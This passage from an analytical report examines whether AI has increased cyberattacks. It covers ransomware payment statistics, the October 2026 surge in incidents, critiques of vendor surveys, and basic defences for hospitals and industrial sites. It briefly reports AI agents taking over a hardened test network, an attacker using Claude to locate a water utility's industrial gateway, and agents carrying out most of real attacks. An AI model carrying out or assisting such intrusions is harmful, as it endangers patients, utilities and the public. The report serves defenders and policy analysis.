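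For industrial security staff, the strongest evidence is still the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's experiment, in which experts reconstructed an attack in hours instead of weeks. Wieczorek suggests that AI could also write protections for equipment of which only a dozen examples exist. This is plausible, because no company would develop a product for 12 customers, but Wieczorek's employer sells security services and Alspach reports no measurements. Someone would also have to take responsibility for installing the protection on a running plant, and Wieczorek doesn't expect AI to help with that.

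### Basic protections against an AI agent

Faster patching would not close many of the ways into a hospital. In Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), exploited vulnerabilities were the first step in 20% of healthcare breaches, compared with 38% in manufacturing. Deceptive messages accounted for another 14% of healthcare breaches, and stolen or guessed passwords for 11%.

After testing Mythos Preview in April, AISI advised organisations to get the basics right, including updates, access controls and record-keeping. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* likewise calls effective security controls the best defence as more flaws are found. Since then, AI agents have taken over AISI's hardened network, so the basics may no longer be enough. Protections that remove an attacker's route or limit the damage should remain more effective than those that depend on the attacker overlooking a mistake.

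**Taking controllers off the internet** closes one route to them, even for a highly capable agent, and owners don't have to wait for a patch. Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 20 million industrial devices visible online. Owners can act quickly when they have to. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the number of exposed Danfoss controllers in France had fallen by 71% after a cyberattack. But some owners put their controllers online so that engineers could work remotely, and they will need a safer way to do that.

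**Stronger login checks** would have stopped the password thief at Change Healthcare, and they matter just as much in industry. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals, and about half of the incidents they reported involved unauthorised access from outside. Only 13% of organisations had fully adopted advanced controls on remote access, such as recording what each visitor does. An AI agent with a stolen password has no special advantage against a second login check, but it may not need one if someone at the help desk can be talked into resetting the account. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that phone calls of this kind began 11% of the break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated in 2025.

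**Separating networks** keeps an intruder on the billing office's network away from the pumps, but only if nobody has left a connection open. Dragos found poor separation in 81% of its assessments, though its clients may not be typical. Agents are good at finding such mistakes, as AISI learned from its own platform. Alspach describes an attacker who broke into the office network of a water utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026 and used Claude to investigate it. Claude identified a gateway to the industrial equipment. Defenders can use an agent to look for the same openings first, if they can do so without disturbing the machinery.

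**Tested backups** limit the damage even when every other protection has failed, which is why ransomware gangs now try to destroy them. Kutscher recommends keeping backups outside the organisation's main system of accounts and in storage that nobody can alter, so that an agent that took over the main network couldn't delete them. Backups don't stop criminals from publishing stolen records, and restoring from them can be slow. In Christopher's survey, 19% of industrial incidents took more than a month to fix.

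The speed of attacks is the other difficulty. In the print-management campaign, attackers compromised 11 organisations within 26 seconds, too fast for a human to intervene between the first and the last. Taking over a whole network takes much longer, about 15 hours in AISI's hardest test, but a small hospital with nobody on duty overnight might lose most of that time.

### Who gets ahead

Well-funded defenders may end up safer than they were before AI. They can search their own systems, employ people to check the findings and patch the most dangerous flaws within days. Small hospitals and water utilities face the same improved attackers, often with old equipment and no security staff.

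Size doesn't guarantee good security, though. Infosecurity Magazine also reported in October that billion-dollar companies were twice as likely to leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched. This may be partly because they have more computers, and so more chances to miss one. A clinic with ten computers that update themselves could easily be better patched than a large hospital group, but it would have difficulty with everything that doesn't update itself.

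Cheaper attacks may also put small organisations at greater risk. Poireault reports that Moody's analysts still consider organisations with large networks particularly exposed but, like Anthropic, expect AI to make smaller targets more worthwhile for attackers. If large organisations also become harder to break into, criminals who will accept any victim will have another reason to target small ones.

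Small organisations could catch up if others did the security work for them. Software makers already do some of it when they install patches automatically, and regulators could require more of suppliers and utilities. In Christopher's survey, regulated industrial sites had about as many incidents as others but roughly half as many that caused financial losses or endangered safety. That comparison rests on very few cases. About 73 respondents reported an incident, which suggests that only about nine had financial losses or compromised data and six had incidents that endangered safety. Regulated sites may also have been richer to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

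The US government has less power to impose such rules on water utilities. The EPA told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that wastewater systems and some drinking water systems were not required to assess their cybersecurity risks, and that the EPA had limited legal authority to change this. The EPA can still offer help. WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency found vulnerabilities at 277 of the country's tens of thousands of systems in 2025 and worked with the utilities on fixes such as better login checks.

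## Whether attacks and losses have risen

If AI has created many new attackers, and defenders have gained less from it, attacks and losses should be rising. But both totals depend on defenders as well as attackers. Better backups can reduce ransom payments even as attacks rise, and one very expensive break-in can raise a whole year's losses. Between 2023 and 2025, criminals named more victims but collected less in ransoms. In October 2026, most of the security firms that Reuters surveyed reported a sharp rise in break-ins, too recent to appear in any annual statistics.

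### Ransoms and named victims

Researchers count ransomware attacks mainly from leak sites, where gangs name victims who haven't paid. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* gives Chainalysis's total of ransom payments for that year, and The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives Chainalysis's totals for later years.

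| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransoms, first count | $1.1 billion | $813 million | $820 million |
| Ransoms, later count | – | $892 million | About $900 million expected |
| Share of victims who paid | 72% | 63% | 29% |
| Median payment | – | $12,738 | $59,565 |
| Attacks compared with the year before | – | Steady | Up 50% |

In 2022, 79% of ransomware victims paid, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. Campus Technology's *Attackers Change Tactics as Ransomware Payoffs Decline* (2025) reports that the number of attacks held steady in 2024.

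Ransom revenue was probably flat in 2025, after a large fall in 2024. The headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* is misleading about payments because the 8% is the difference between the first count for 2025 and the revised count for 2024. Comparing the first counts for both years gives a rise of about 1%, and so does comparing the revised 2024 count with the revised count Chainalysis expects for 2025.

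If attacks rose by 50% while the share of victims who paid fell from 63% to 29%, about 31% fewer victims paid. Those who did paid much more, which Chainalysis attributes to gangs targeting larger victims. An influx of beginners extorting small businesses would probably have lowered the median payment.

The 50% rise in attacks may not be real, though. SANS, a security training organisation, notes that gangs may name more victims because fewer are paying. For example, if gangs attacked 1,000 organisations a year and named everyone who didn't pay, a fall in the share who pay from 60% to 40% would raise the number of named victims from 400 to 600. That is a 50% increase with the same number of attacks.

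Growth was slower in early 2026. Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half of the year, 6% more than in the first half of 2025, according to Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (Coker, 2026) reports that attacks then rose by 19% from June to July, but the second quarter had been unusually quiet.

Estimates of how many victims pay also depend on whom researchers ask. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the ransomware cases the company handled for victims in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. In a survey for Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), 48% of victims whose data attackers had locked said they paid. A report described in Financier Worldwide's *Ransomware continues to pose biggest cyber threat*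 found that the share of victims who paid rose from 14% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, while Chainalysis found that it fell by more than half in 2025. Most of the evidence points to fewer victims paying, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

### Losses that ransoms leave out

Ransoms are a small part of the harm. According to The Record, the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion of economic damage, about three times all the ransoms Chainalysis had traced for that year. One attack this large can hide any change in the losses from hundreds of smaller ones. Sophos puts the average cost of recovering from an attack at $1.7 million, excluding any ransom, up 11% from a year earlier.

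Police figures cover more kinds of crime but miss many victims. The FBI's internet crime centre recorded $12.5 billion of reported losses in 2023 and $16.6 billion in 2024, mostly from fraud. Ransomware victims reported losing only about $12.5 million in 2024, although Chainalysis traced $892 million in ransoms worldwide. Many victims don't report attacks to the FBI, and its ransomware figure leaves out lost business and repairs.

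Insurers have data only on their own customers, but they have better records of what each attack cost. The cyber insurer Coalition reported that ransomware claims became slightly less frequent in 2024 and that their average cost fell by 7%, to $292,000. Neither source shows a surge in ransomware losses, but the data from both ends before AI agents could carry out much of an attack.

### The surge of October 2026

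Guy Segal, chief executive of the Israeli security firm Sygnia, told Reuters that on 29 October 2026 the firm turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms, and most reported large increases in October, many of them between 30% and 100% (*Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, Claims Journal, 2026).

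| Firm | Change in incidents | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | More than doubled | 2026 average |
| Kroll | Up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Up 41% | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen | Up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos and Huntress | Flat | October 2025 |

Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, writes that breaches have doubled, but a doubling is at the top of the usual range. Some of the other increases firms reported are in requests for help, which can grow faster than breaches because victims call another firm when one turns them away. A firm's caseload can also grow because it wins more customers.

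Still, a real rise is likely because so many firms reported increases. It came one to two months after GLM-5.3's weights became available, and during a wave of vulnerability disclosures that gave every attacker new ways to break in. The firms mostly blame AI agents, but the survey doesn't show how many of the attacks involved AI or who carried them out.

Of the firms' reports, Rapid7's is closest to the pattern that unskilled newcomers might produce. Christiaan Beek, a vice president there, said that minor intrusions were spiking while severe incidents stayed level. But experienced criminals could produce the same pattern by using agents to try many more targets. At Sophos, the number of incidents was flat but billable hours rose by 23%, so the average case took more work.

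The harm from October may take a long time to appear in statistics. Chainalysis published its 2025 count in February 2026, and its 2024 count grew by almost 10% after publication. Harm to patients can take even longer to emerge, as it did after the Synnovis attack.

#### Criminals too busy to collect

In an anecdote that came out of the survey, Segal said that an American company had tried to pay a ransomware gang, which replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* turned this into a headline about hackers launching so many AI-based attacks that they couldn't collect their ransoms.

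The original story is one gang's reply to one victim, told by the head of a firm that sells help to victims. Segal thinks criminals are struggling with the number of break-ins, but the gang didn't mention AI. It might have been stalling to pressure the victim, or short of negotiators for some other reason.

If the gang really had more victims than it could handle, that would suggest established criminals were working faster, and it would fit Hughes and colleagues' argument that administrative work limits criminal businesses more than hacking does. If the attacks came from many newcomers working alone, victims would more likely have no one reliable to pay.

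### How many attacks involve AI

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* widely publicised a figure from Semperis, a company that sells security products. The article's first sentence reports that 84% of surveyed victims had experienced attacks in which criminals exploited AI, whereas the headline presents the figure as a share of attacks. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, all from organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack.

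The difference matters because 69% of the organisations had been hit more than once within a year. If AI played a part in a random 30% of attacks and each victim suffered five attacks, about 83% of victims would have experienced at least one attack involving AI.

Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* also defines AI-based attacks very broadly, counting attacks that "weaponized AI in some way". It reports that 40% of respondents were victims of such an attack and that 44% said attackers had exploited the organisation's own AI agents or systems. Someone who hijacks a company's AI assistant may not use AI to do it, so the 44% figure is weak evidence about whether AI helps beginners attack.

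The two percentages add up to exactly 84%. If Semperis simply added them, the total is right only if no victim belonged to both groups. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, 44% of victims would belong to at least one.

Victims also have trouble telling whether an attacker used AI. Even Bitdefender's investigators could only infer its use in the 3AM case. A respondent who received a well-written deceptive email may have assumed that AI wrote it. The survey is reasonable evidence that security staff often believe AI was involved, but it can't establish what share of attacks actually involved it.

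Other figures have similar problems. The figure in Proofpoint's *65% of Organizations Affected by Ransomware Say AI Made Attacks More Effective* (2026) also reflects the opinions of security staff, and Proofpoint, too, sells security products. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, another security company, found that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. The number of AI-enabled attacks can double without any increase in total attacks if criminals who used to work without AI start using it.

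Guru and colleagues contributed some of their results to Verizon's 2026 breach report, so the report isn't an independent check on Anthropic's findings about AI. Its yearly totals also depend partly on which organisations share their records, so they are a poor guide to whether attacks have become more common.

### Signs of a wider pool

A rise in attacks can't show whether there are more attackers or existing ones are attacking more often. The details of the attacks may help distinguish the two.

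| Sign | With many newcomers | With existing criminals working faster | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | More new groups and lone attackers | The same groups with more victims each | More groups, but no clear rise in lone attackers |
| Victims | Mostly small | More of every size | Mixed |
| Errors | More faulty ransomware and lost keys | About as many errors per attack as before | Faulty ransomware from many small groups |
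| Attempts per success | More | Similar, unless they try harder targets | Not measured |

The number of ransomware groups has grown. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the security consultancy S-RM dealt with 67 groups in 2025, up from 58 the year before, and that some inexperienced ones ignored the trade's norms. By the third quarter of 2026, no group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases.

However, police operations could have caused this without AI. When a large gang breaks up, its members may form several small ones, so the number of groups can rise even if the number of criminals falls. Police disrupted the BlackCat and LockBit gangs in the winter of 2023 to 2024. Europol, the FBI and several countries then jointly targeted the makers of software that criminals use to prepare ransomware attacks, in Operation Endgame. Britain, the United States and other governments also imposed sanctions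 on companies that hosted criminals' servers.

Chainalysis thinks police action broke up the ransomware trade into smaller, independent operations. Many of these use ransomware so badly designed that victims can recover their data without paying. One would expect beginners to use faulty software, but a skilled affiliate who lost access to LockBit's software might also have to use something worse.

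The share of attacks by people working alone is a more direct sign of a wider pool of attackers. Lone attackers accounted for 6% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, tied for the largest share, but they had also ranked first in the second quarter. Coveware also saw growth in "rogue affiliate" operations, so some lone attackers probably gained their skills in a gang. Its figures don't show a surge in beginners working alone before October.

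The evidence on whether ransomware victims are getting smaller is mixed. *Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports heavier attacks on small and medium-sized businesses in 2026. Yet the median payment in Coveware's cases rose 167% in one quarter, to $400,000, while the average fell 45%, to about $1 million. Coveware attributes this to attackers demanding more from mid-sized companies while large ones refused to pay millions. Because only about a fifth of its cases ended in a payment, a few unusual payments could have moved both numbers a lot.

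Nobody counts most failed attacks, so the number of attempts per success is unknown. That number would be most informative about unskilled attackers, who should fail more often than experienced ones. More victims now refuse to pay, but this does not show that more attacks fail technically, because a criminal can break in and still go unpaid.

#### Cheaper ways in

The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the crime-prevention firm Darkweb IQ reported in The Record. Chainalysis thinks AI is helping criminals break into networks on an industrial scale and sell the access. Spending on access stayed at about $14 million a year, so the same money may now buy access to roughly three times as many networks. That would make it cheaper for beginners to start, but established gangs can buy more too. Darkweb IQ also says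 much of the cheap access is of limited use.

The ways attackers got in don't suggest that AI had given many people new exploits by early 2026. In Sophos' survey, the share of ransomware attacks that began with an exploited vulnerability fell from 32% to 18% in a year. The number of these attacks therefore fell too, unless total attacks rose by almost 80% or more. Half of the attacks began with malicious or deceptive emails, which AI can help write but which took little technical skill even before AI.

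Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ransomware Report Finds AI Accelerating, Not Replacing Human-Led Attacks* describes a study of attacks in 2025, conducted by another security company, Securin. Securin concluded that AI was both helping more people take part and speeding up human-led attacks. The two effects can occur together, and most of these signs are too weak to show how large each effect is.

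### Official forecasts and their record

The NCSC forecast in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It also expected AI to help novice criminals and hacktivists get into systems. Attacks increased by most counts, but the forecast didn't specify how large the increase would be, and the increase alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. The forecast about novices looks premature, since chatbots gave beginners only modest help in RAND's late 2025 trial.

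The NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, while its total caseload barely changed, from 430 to 429. It linked a substantial share of its cases to states and highly capable criminals. This looks more like skilled attackers doing greater damage than a large increase in amateur attacks, but the caseload is weaker evidence about amateurs because their attacks might be too small for the NCSC to handle.

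In May 2025, the NCSC judged that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would still have to take part. As of December 2026, this forecast has roughly held for known attacks. Agents carried out most of the JadePuffer attack and the print-management campaign, but people started both, and neither used especially advanced methods. In tests, however, models have already completed advanced attacks without human help, as GPT-6.2 Astra did on AISI's hardened network.

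The NCSC forecast in 2026 that Britain's critical infrastructure would face AI-powered attacks within two years. This forecast is harder to judge so far. Attackers reportedly shut down a British power plant in the summer, but that would count only if they had used AI, which no one has shown.
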